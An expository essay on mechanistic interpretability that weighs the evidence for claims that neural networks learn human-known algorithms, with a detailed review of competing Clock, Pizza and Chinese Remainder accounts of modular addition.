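# How surprised should we be when learned circuits match human-designed algorithms?

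## What it means for a network to match a known algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, how the network gets from its input to its output. Programmers don't write this procedure by hand. They set up a large formula with adjustable numbers, and an automatic process adjusts them until the formula gives good answers on example data. Several times, researchers have worked out a network's procedure and reported that it was one they already knew. A network that had learned to compute remainders appeared to add using trigonometry. Language models appeared to copy from an earlier match in the text, and a network that had seen only lists of Othello moves appeared to keep track of the board. Networks given a few data points appeared to fit a line through them by gradient descent,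 the method engineers use to train networks.

Here, a known algorithm is a procedure that people had described before anyone reported it inside a network. A match is a reported correspondence between a known algorithm and what a network does. Matches could mean that networks and people tend to arrive at the same solution to the same problem. They could also mean that researchers recognise algorithms they already know and overlook others.

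### Inside a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For each input, every neuron takes a value, called its activation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the parts of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and describes a neuron that has a high activation when the picture shows a car. The connections between neurons have weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A positive weight from a wheel-detecting neuron to the car neuron means that a wheel in the picture raises the car neuron's activation.

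Most language models have a design known as the transformer, which adds attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. When a model completes "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", some head has to bring the name "Anna" forward to the end of the sentence. (Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and it is one of the field's standard test pieces.)

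A training run is the process of training a network once, from random starting weights to final weights. The seed is the number that fixes the starting weights, so two runs with the same data but different seeds can produce networks that have different weights and sometimes use different procedures.

A circuit is a part of a trained network, including its connections, that a researcher believes performs a particular computation. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit that detects dog heads. One pathway responds to heads facing left, and a mirrored pathway responds to heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

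Researchers use a few main tools to support claims about circuits. A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, such as whether a given square of an Othello board is empty. Ablation means blanking a component to see what the network loses. For example, a researcher might set the wheel detectors to zero and check whether the network still recognises cars. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from a different input. A researcher could run the model on the sentence about Anna and Tom, paste in one head's activations from a version where Anna does the giving, and see whether the answer switches from "Anna" to "Tom". If it does, that head carries information that decides the name.

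### Outputs, stored quantities, steps

A network can match a known algorithm in its outputs, in the intermediate values it stores, or in its steps, and these are claims of very different strength.

Matching outputs are weak evidence that two programs use the same method. Suppose someone wants the cheapest set of cables that connects every town in a region. One program finds it quickly with an efficient rule, and another tries every possible set and keeps the cheapest. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) uses this problem to show that identical input-output behaviour is far too coarse a test, because nobody would call these two programs the same algorithm.

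Finding an algorithm's intermediate values inside a network is only somewhat better evidence of a match. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, trained 100 very small networks to turn a number x into 2x + 2. A network could double x and then add 2, which should produce 2x as an intermediate value, or add 1 and then double, which should produce x + 1. Simple probes recovered both values perfectly from all three hidden layers, because each is a straight-line function of the input. A researcher looking for either algorithm would therefore have found evidence of it. *Position* (2024), a critique of inflated claims about AI, makes the general point that a successful probe shows only that a network has learned information relevant to the property in question. It doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

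For a match in steps, the stored quantities have to do the work: if someone changes one of them, the later ones must change as the algorithm dictates. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this exact. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the one into interventions on the other. The algorithm is then a faithful abstraction of the network if

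τ(Run(L after intervention i)) = Run(H after intervention ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, tampering with the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the tampering and applying it to the algorithm.

In their worked example, an algorithm takes four bits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and then checks whether those two results agree. A network of thirteen units, counting inputs and output, computes the same function. Two of its hidden units hold equal values exactly when the first two bits are equal. Setting those units to the values they take for an equal pair, whatever the actual input, changes the network's output just as forcing the first result to "yes" would change the algorithm's, an effect that a probe could not have established.

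Morrison and colleagues also tried to tell their two candidates apart by retraining each network on new tasks and measuring how long it took. Turning "double, then add 2" into a procedure for 4x + 2 takes one change, and turning it into one for 4x + 4 takes two. The reverse is true for "add 1, then double". On this test, 13 of the 100 networks behaved as if they doubled first, 54 as if they added first, and 33 fit neither pattern. A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. But when they tested a tiny network that they had wired by hand to double first, the result depended on which learning rule they used for the retraining. The test therefore detects something real about how a network learns, but it is still unclear whether that is the network's algorithm.

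### How abstractly to describe an algorithm

Even when the steps seem to match, people can disagree about what counts as a single step. The usual way to think about this comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose 1982 book *Vision* distinguished three levels for describing a machine that processes information. His example was a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because the rules we want for combining prices (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, a refund cancels a purchase) define addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine does this. The register writes numbers in decimal digits, adds from the right and carries. The level of implementation covers the wires and transistors. Marr observed that a child who adds in columns on paper may be using the same algorithm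 as the register, though the two are physically very different.

So the claim that two systems use the same algorithm can be true at one level and false at another. Even within the middle level, sameness is hard to define. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) consider Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder, so that 10 and 3 become 3 and 1 in one step. Another subtracts repeatedly, so that 10 goes to 7, then 4, then 1. Reasonable people disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two, and the difference disappears on a computer so primitive that the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly. Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise relation captures the ordinary notion of sameness.

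"Gradient descent" names a broad family of procedures. Adam, one member of that family, specifies how to compute each update, and a running program must also set the step size. A network could fit the broad description and none of the narrower ones. Algorithms for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock face, can also be described more or less broadly. Earlier researchers described two different algorithms, Clock and Pizza, which *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reclassifies as two implementations of a single, more abstract one.

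*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network has a perfectly accurate explanation at the most detailed level of description, the complete record of its own arithmetic, but this record is neither concise nor illuminating. At the most abstract level, every network that adds correctly matches "addition". A researcher who is free to choose the level after seeing the network will usually find one in between where a match holds, so researchers need to choose the level in advance. This choice is harder for a neural network than for a cash register because, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

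### Two different surprises

When researchers publish a claim that a network converged on a known algorithm, the convergence (if it happened) and the report of it are separate events. Either can be surprising without the other.

The case for expecting convergence is called the universality hypothesis, the claim that different networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. The best argument for it is that if a problem allows only a few good procedures that training can easily reach, separate networks should end up near one of them, and a mathematician working on the same problem might too. Olah and colleagues proposed the hypothesis as a speculation in 2020. They had found curve detectors in four families of vision network, but called this evidence anecdotal. They also offered an alternative explanation for such similarities, that two different features can be correlated,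 as a fur detector and a dog detector would be.

Later evidence is mixed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects studies in which networks with different seeds, sizes and designs learned similar representations, with more similarity among larger and better networks. But *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that only 1 to 5% of neurons recurred across GPT-2 language models with different random starts. These results are compatible, because two layers can hold the same information but spread it over their neurons differently. The distinction between weak and strong forms of the hypothesis in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) seems to fit this evidence best. The weak form held in the paper's small networks, which all used variants of one general method. The strong form failed because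 networks of the same design differed in which components they learned and in what order.

Universality would not by itself explain matches with *human* algorithms, because networks might all converge on something nobody had thought of. For example, Olah and colleagues found neurons they had not anticipated, which respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other. These neurons probably help to find the edges of objects against a blurred background, and they recur across the same four families of network as the curve detectors.

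The opposing suspicion is that researchers report familiar algorithms because those are the ones they can recognise. A network contains far more activations than anyone can examine, and the tools for examining them are flexible. Reports of familiar algorithms would therefore accumulate even if training had no tendency to produce them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, lists distinguishing accurate explanations from "artifacts of human-imposed narratives" as a key challenge. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against both projecting human ways of working onto models and dismissing a robust and general mechanism because people do not work that way.

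### What a report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how the two surprises combine. In its odds form it reads:

odds of a true match after the report = odds before × (chance of a report if the match is true ÷ chance of a report if it is false)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before anyone examines a network, the odds that it uses a certain known algorithm are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Suppose also that researchers would report a match 90% of the time if the network did use the algorithm. If they would also report one 60% of the time when it didn't, a reported match multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which makes them 1.5 to 4, a probability of 27%. If they would report a match only 5% of the time when it didn't, a reported match multiplies the odds by 18, which makes them 18 to 4, a probability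 of 82%.

If 20 of 100 such networks really use the algorithm, researchers report a match in 18 of them. With the lax method, they also report a match in 48 of the other 80, so only 27% of the reported matches are real. The strict method reduces those 48 false matches to 4, so 18 of 22 reported matches are real. Detecting all 20 true matches instead of 90% of them would raise the lax method's figure only from 27% to 29%. The lax method also reports a match in 66 of every 100 networks, so a reported match is unsurprising.

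How much we can learn from a reported match therefore depends almost entirely on how often the method would report a match that isn't there. Confirmation bias makes these false matches more common. Even honest researchers can favour the result they expected, most obviously when they choose runs, a mathematical basis or a metric, or when they stop at the first explanation that fits.

McCracken and colleagues note that earlier work on modular addition relied on representative networks from a few seeds. The 100 networks that learned 2x + 2 show why this is risky. A researcher who expected doubling to come first, and kept training new networks until one worked that way, would need about eight attempts on average. The researcher could then publish an accurate description of that network even though it was not typical.

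The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which can be rewritten in other coordinates without losing information, for example by replacing two activations with their sum and their difference. An algorithm may be visible in only some coordinates, so searching for good ones is legitimate, but the search can have too much freedom. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with arbitrarily complicated changes of coordinates, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network maps perfectly onto any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, passed a patching test for an indirect-object algorithm with 100% accuracy. Because such a method finds a match whether or not there is one, its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and a match found this way is no evidence for the algorithm. Allowing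 only linear changes of coordinates prevents this, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which they do not always do. Sutter and colleagues also found that the coordinates needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, which suggests that a match in simple coordinates is informative.

To decide whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour, a researcher needs a metric, such as how much worse the model performs without the circuit or how well the circuit performs alone. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran thousands of combinations of published settings on one small model, GPT-2 small, and one task, indirect object identification, then summarised each resulting circuit by its size and the layers where the work took place. Two such summaries disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common summary placed the work in early layers, and the second most common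 placed it in late layers. Fixing the metric lowered the disagreement to 59.4%, a larger drop than fixing any other single choice produced. A circuit's size and location don't specify its algorithm, and results may be more consistent in other models. Still, an analyst who favoured a particular answer could easily have found published settings that produced it.

Researchers can stop too early if they accept an explanation because it yields the right answers and survives an ablation test. Rival explanations yield the right answers too, but their errors can distinguish them. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and he used such failures to reject his own first account of how the brain combines the images from two eyes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to circuits that researchers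 had checked by ablating the rest of the model. It scored the circuits' agreement with the full model separately on the questions the model got right and the questions it got wrong. Many of the circuits closely reproduced the correct answers but missed most of the mistakes.

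## Modular addition: competing accounts of the learned algorithm

In modular addition, 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12, just as three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The task is small enough that researchers can run a network on every possible pair of inputs, and it has become the most closely studied case of a reported match. Researchers have analyzed thousands of these networks and still disagree about which algorithm they use.

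### The first report

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. The network receives two numbers and an equals sign, gives each of the 113 possible answers a score called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit. It was trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

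The procedure they reported starts with the embedding, the list of learned numbers that represents each input inside the network. The embedding places the input a on a circle at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. Each number lies k places further round the circle than the one before, so consecutive numbers are neighbours when k = 1 and 14 places apart when k = 14.

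The network then combines the points for a and b, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the point for a + b. The circle takes care of the wrapping, because going all the way round leads back to the start. To score a candidate answer c, the network uses a third identity:

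cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate, so the network can store them in its output weights. The result has its maximum, 1, when c is the right answer. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results, each with its own weight α:

logit(c) ≈ Σ α cos(w(a + b − c))

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from both frequencies easily separates it from the right answer.

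The evidence for this account began with an apparently unplanned observation. According to the paper's list of contributions, Tom Lieberum found "surprising periodicity" inside an early version of the network. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, then showed that the embedding had appreciable content at only 6 of 56 possible frequencies. Five of these mattered later in the network. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of a sine and a cosine at each of the five, with an error below 0.55%. A weighted sum of five cosines, as in the formula above, accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits.

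The team also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the network's loss (its measure of error), while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Four more networks with different seeds showed the same pattern, although each used only three or four frequencies, and these differed between networks.

The fit was looser in some other set-ups. The formula accounted for 84% to 99% of the variance in all but one of the networks trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In the exception, which was trained on 80% of the pairs, it accounted for 63.9%, even though the network's answers were almost perfect. Nanda and colleagues concluded that all of these networks used "some variation" of the algorithm.

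Most of this evidence concerns the beginning and the end of the procedure. The step in between requires the network to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), but a neuron only adds its inputs using fixed weights and, in these networks, replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU). Attention can multiply, because it scales the information from one token by an amount that depends on the other tokens. The team found that two of the four attention heads produced such products, and that quadratic expressions in the sines and cosines of a single frequency closely described 433 of the 512 neurons. They didn't explain how the neurons turned their inputs into cos(w(a + b)).

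### Clock and Pizza on a twelve-hour dial

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this procedure the Clock and asked what happens in a network that can't use attention to multiply. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights, so its attention could only add the two embeddings. Both kinds learned the task perfectly and usually arranged the numbers on circles.

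A twelve-hour dial is enough to show how each could work. Measure angles clockwise from 12, so that each hour is 30°, the cosine gives the height above the centre, and the sine gives the distance to the right. Then 10 o'clock is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 o'clock is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The Clock identities give

cosine: 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sine: −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

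The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The multiplication added the angles 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°.

The Pizza, the algorithm Zhong and colleagues proposed for constant attention, averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), well inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. That is half of the 30° we want. The midpoint of 6 and 7, another pair that adds up to 1, lies near the rim at 195°. Doubling 195° gives 390°, which is again 30°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the line through 15° and 195°, and each other sum has its own line. The network therefore has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

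In symbols, the midpoint has the coordinates

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2)

The last factor in each line gives a direction at half the angle of the answer. The absolute value of the shared factor, cos(w(a − b)/2), is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and its sign determines which side of the centre the midpoint is on.

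The network still has to double the angle. One way to do this uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for these neurons, because |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For 10 and 3, the approximation gives 27° instead of 30°, which is still closest to 1 o'clock. Taking absolute values removes the sign of the shared factor but keeps its size, so the two algorithms end with different logits:

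Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The score Pizza gives the correct answer therefore depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, and it is zero for inputs on opposite sides of the dial. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, although one adds up to 8 and the other to 10, so Pizza can't distinguish them. Clock can, because 30° + 210° is 240°, or 8 o'clock, while 60° + 240° is 300°, or 10 o'clock.

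With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Using several circles helps, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut the constant-attention network's embedding down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

### Tests that separate the two

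To test for the extra factor, Zhong and colleagues isolated each of three circles in the constant-attention network and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the Pizza formula about 99%.

They also devised two measures that work without isolating a circle. One of them, distance irrelevance, is the spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by their spread among all pairs. The ratio is close to 0 if the difference determines the score, as in Pizza. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

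Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the embedding of a affects a logit in the same way as an identical change to the embedding of b. The effects should match in Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two embeddings. In Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. The average similarity was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one.

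The gradient result for constant attention rules out Clock, but the network's design had nearly ruled it out already. A network that can only add the two embeddings will respond almost equally to changes in either, whatever its neurons do afterwards. The responses can differ slightly because a side connection carries one of the embeddings past the attention layer. The 99% fit is better evidence for Pizza, because the neurons could have done many other things with the sum.

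The evidence that the ordinary network used Clock was more indirect. The network had asymmetric gradients, and its scores didn't depend much on a − b. But after the researchers isolated a circle, the scores for correct answers varied with a + b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. They suggested that this happened because the network's last step was imperfect.

To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, they trained networks with attention ranging from constant to ordinary. Networks tended to learn Clock when attention was stronger and Pizza when layers were wider. After several tries, they even found Pizza in a very wide network with fully ordinary attention. Some networks may also have used Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

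### Networks that used neither

These comparisons cover only networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, 34.31% passed the test for circularity. For transformers with two, three and four layers, the rates were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. In some of the other networks, the embeddings lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind these shapes for later work.

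The 34.31% of networks that counted as circular came from a sample that included many unusual designs, because the researchers had deliberately varied the strength of attention and the width of the layers. The test was also strict. A network counted as circular only if its four main directions of variation matched pure waves with an average score of at least 99.5%. An embedding that mixed two frequencies in one direction could fail this test and still use both. The result therefore doesn't show that two thirds of ordinary transformers do something unrelated to circles. But the data don't show how many of the excluded networks mixed frequencies in this way, so the 34.31% limits how broadly a claim about Clock and Pizza can apply.

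Some later work started from the familiar Fourier account. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites the finding that networks without attention can use other algorithms, but assumes the trigonometric one because its own transformer has attention. The wide Pizza network shows that this inference isn't safe. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) starts from the same account and redesigns the network to remove the freedom to memorise in other ways, to try to skip the long delay before generalisation. That is a sensible engineering experiment, but if a network built this way used circles, we would learn little about which algorithms unconstrained networks tend to learn.

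### What the neurons do

Both original accounts described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out. Zhong and colleagues confirmed, mostly by running the layer on all inputs, that it doubles the angle. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the layer does this in networks with constant attention.

Each neuron in such a network has a preferred direction, which we can write as an angle φ. Its activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), so it is active when the midpoint lies roughly in the right direction. Its output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The 2 is what doubles the angle. If the preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle, then adding up the contributions of all the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is

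∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs.

In the network they studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the exact area by 3% to 5%. They also derived an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair. This limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%, but a wrong account of the neurons would probably have given no useful limit. They then trained networks from 151 seeds to check whether each neuron had the same main frequency in its input as in its output, which the explanation requires. This was true of every neuron in 100 of the networks, and of all but a few neurons in 27 more.

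Yip and colleagues also found a problem for earlier work that relied on fitting formulas to logits. Their networks had constant attention and averaged the two points, as Pizza requires, but the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the complete logits and the Pizza formula only 86%.

The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice the first. This adds a term to the logits proportional to

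−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so the new term supports the right answer where Pizza fails. If the new term has half the weight of the original one, the factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, whereas with Pizza alone it ranges from 0 to 1. The logits then depend only weakly on a − b and look like a Clock's.

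Zhong and colleagues had also seen circles at double the frequency, with the same compensating formula, but found that these circles made little difference to their network's final predictions. They got their 99% fit for Pizza from isolated circles, which would have excluded this compensation.

Nanda and colleagues found that cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, which is good evidence that the network ends with cos(w(a + b − c)). But the 98% figure shows that networks that average the points can produce an equally good fit. The likelihood ratio between Clock and Pizza is therefore close to 1, and the finding is almost no evidence that the network reached cos(w(a + b − c)) by multiplying.

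### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues see behind both Clock and Pizza is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a very old result in number theory. If a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the theorem lets us solve a problem separately for each factor and combine the results. On the dial, the modulus is 12, which is 3 × 4. The sum 10 + 3 has remainder 1 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10 o'clock. It also has remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9 o'clock, and only 1 o'clock meets both conditions.

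Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset. A neuron whose frequency divides the modulus can respond equally to every member of a coset. But 59 and 113 are prime, so the theorem can't be used to split them up. A neuron can instead respond to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, most strongly to those in the middle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different, loosely defined group, and the right answer is the one number that scores highly for every frequency.

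This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Let n be the modulus, and suppose the network adds up m cosines at random frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the top score if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

By this formula, an even chance of a 10% margin requires 4 frequencies when n is 59 and 8 when n is 5,900. The number of frequencies grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus, which is written O(log n). The researchers found logarithmic growth in practice for transformers with both kinds of attention and for simpler networks without attention, with both prime and composite moduli. The three to five frequencies in the first report's main set-up are about what one would expect.

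The prediction does not hold for networks with one layer of neurons and no learned embedding. Earlier work had found that these networks use every available frequency, about n/2 of them. McCracken and colleagues confirmed that adding either a learned embedding or a second layer reduces this number, but they say they don't know why.

Their paper gives an unusually open account of how the hypothesis developed. They first expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact theorem, and early results seemed to support this, since the networks tended to use frequencies that divided the modulus. Then they noticed that a network often had only one such frequency, alongside others that didn't divide the modulus, and that neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike. So they widened the notion of a coset to cover both. Researchers often improve hypotheses this way, but it means that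 the paper reports a match with an algorithm adjusted to fit the networks. That match is less surprising than one with the original theorem would have been.

### A disc inside the Clock

The strongest challenge to Clock came in December 2025 from a largely overlapping team. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, looked at the inputs to the neurons, just after attention, where Clock and Pizza should differ most. Earlier work suggested that, before ReLU, each neuron in the first layer holds approximately

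cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

They considered all neurons with the same frequency together and proved what shape their combined values must form. If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, the group carries only two independent quantities, the coordinates of the midpoint between a and b. Plotted for all pairs of inputs, these coordinates fill a disc, as in Pizza. If φ₁ and φ₂ are unrelated, the group carries the coordinates of both points separately, and the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Clock would produce a circle, since pairs with the same sum would already share a single point, but neurons of this form can't produce that circle.

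The researchers then downloaded the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza, and plotted the values of one group of neurons in each. Both plots showed a disc, which is the internal geometry of a Pizza, even though one network was labelled Clock. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in both cases.

For a larger sample, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs: transformers with ordinary attention, transformers with constant attention, and simpler networks that either add the two embeddings or receive them side by side. The main text can be read as giving 703 as the total, but the appendices make clear that it was 2,812. For every neuron, the researchers recorded which pair of inputs activated it most. If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal, that pair should have a = b. In both kinds of transformer, the pairs for most neurons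 were on or near the line a = b, while in networks that received the embeddings side by side they were spread widely.

They measured the gap between designs with a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions. The gap was about 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and the side-by-side networks. They concluded that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

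For networks adding modulo 59, the evidence is good. The disc appeared in the network that had been the example of a Clock, and a large new sample was consistent with this. The general conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. The new networks were trained with a much weaker penalty on large weights than Zhong and colleagues had used, and with small batches rather than the full dataset at each step. The original dispute was about how such choices affect the algorithm, so a survey under one set of choices can't rule out Clock under others. The sample also contained no networks adding modulo 113, the case in which Nanda and colleagues found attention heads computing products.

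Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated the two measures that had separated Clock from Pizza, checking gradients for every combination of a, b and c where the earlier study had sampled 100. The two kinds of transformer now overlapped on both measures, so neither measure can reliably classify a single network. The groups still differed, with gaps on the same statistic of about 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.77 for gradient symmetricity. The researchers label the 0.77 gap a "very strong difference" in their table, which is hard to reconcile with their statement in the text that the two kinds are very close "under all metrics".

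Both findings can be true. The disc describes the values that neurons take on real inputs, while gradient symmetricity describes how the output changes in response to small changes to an embedding. Two networks can have the same neuron values but respond differently to such changes, especially when one can adjust its attention. The paper reports that in transformers with ordinary attention, a few neurons carry an extra term of the kind that multiplication would produce. Most likely, these networks mainly average the two points, as in Pizza, and attention contributes a small amount of multiplication.

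### One algorithm or a loose description

Both unifying papers claim that all these networks use the same algorithm. Whether they are right depends on how much their descriptions rule out, and parts of them rule out very little. One example is the theorem that neurons respond to approximate cosets. McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets so broadly that, as they note in their proof, every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. If we already know that a neuron's response is sinusoidal, we learn nothing new from the theorem.

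The later paper has a similar difficulty. It unites the disc and the torus by claiming that all four designs compute the same map, from a torus (one angle for a and one for b) to a circle (the angle for a + b). But that map is the addition of angles. Any network that places its inputs on circles and gets the right answer must compute it somehow, including Clock. At this level of description, saying that the designs all use the same algorithm is close to saying that they all add correctly, starting from circles.

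Other parts of the unified account could have turned out false, since the networks might have used lookup tables, neurons with no regular waves, or a number of frequencies that grew in proportion to the modulus. McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' values with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. This makes it more likely that some of the networks that failed the circularity test also use waves, although nobody has checked those networks. Networks trained on addition modulo 66 also preferred frequencies that share a factor with 66, a hint of the real Chinese Remainder Theorem that we wouldn't expect if the unification were only verbal.

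Whether the network matches a human algorithm therefore depends on the level at which we describe it. The finding that networks represent numbers as angles at a few frequencies, and score answers with cos(w(a + b − c)), has held up in every reanalysis of networks with circular embeddings. The textbook trigonometry step, multiplying sines and cosines to add the angles, has held up worst. Most of the transformers seem to use Pizza instead, which Zhong and colleagues introduced as a new procedure, so it isn't a known algorithm by the definition used here. The researchers who proposed the multiplication step noticed the waves without looking for them, but their evidence for that step would have looked much the same if the network had been using Pizza.

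## Modular addition: why Fourier features could have been predicted

Researchers did not expect to find waves inside these networks, but waves suit the task for a simple reason. Suppose a network stores one value for each hour on the dial, as a list of twelve numbers. Adding 3 to the input moves along the list by three places. Most lists bear no simple relation to their shifted versions, but shifting a wave changes only its phase. The identities that the Clock uses show that the shifted wave is a fixed mix of cos(wa) and sin(wa), so a network that stores those two values can represent it. Adding any number b rotates the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) by the angle wb, wherever the point started. Since any list is a sum of waves, a mathematician who wanted to simplify shifts would try waves first.

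A match that theory predicts is less surprising and also easier to believe. If a good theory raises the odds of a match from 1:4 to 4:1, then even a lax test that multiplies the odds by only 1.5 brings the probability to 86% instead of 27%. But the theories of modular addition came after the finding. The earliest cites a blog post from August 2022 in which Nanda and Lieberum had already described the algorithm. A theory written afterwards may be based partly on the result it explains, so we need to look at what each one assumes and whether it predicts anything else.

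### An explicit solution

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a formula for weights that solve the task. The network has one layer of neurons, with no attention and no learned embedding. Each neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b, squares the total, and passes the result on to every candidate answer c through an output weight. In the solution, all three weights are waves of the same frequency:

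weight for a: cos(wa + φ₁)

weight for b: cos(wb + φ₂)

weight for c: cos(wc + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

The square of a sum contains twice the product of its two parts, so squaring supplies the multiplication that adding angles requires. Multiplying out everything a neuron does gives nine waves. In one of them the phases cancel, which leaves cos(w(a + b − c)). The other eight keep a leftover phase that varies at random between neurons, so they mostly cancel when the network adds up many neurons. Summed over all frequencies, the surviving wave is a spike at the right answer. (The doubled angle that Yip and colleagues found in networks with constant attention is the special case where φ₁ and φ₂ are equal.)

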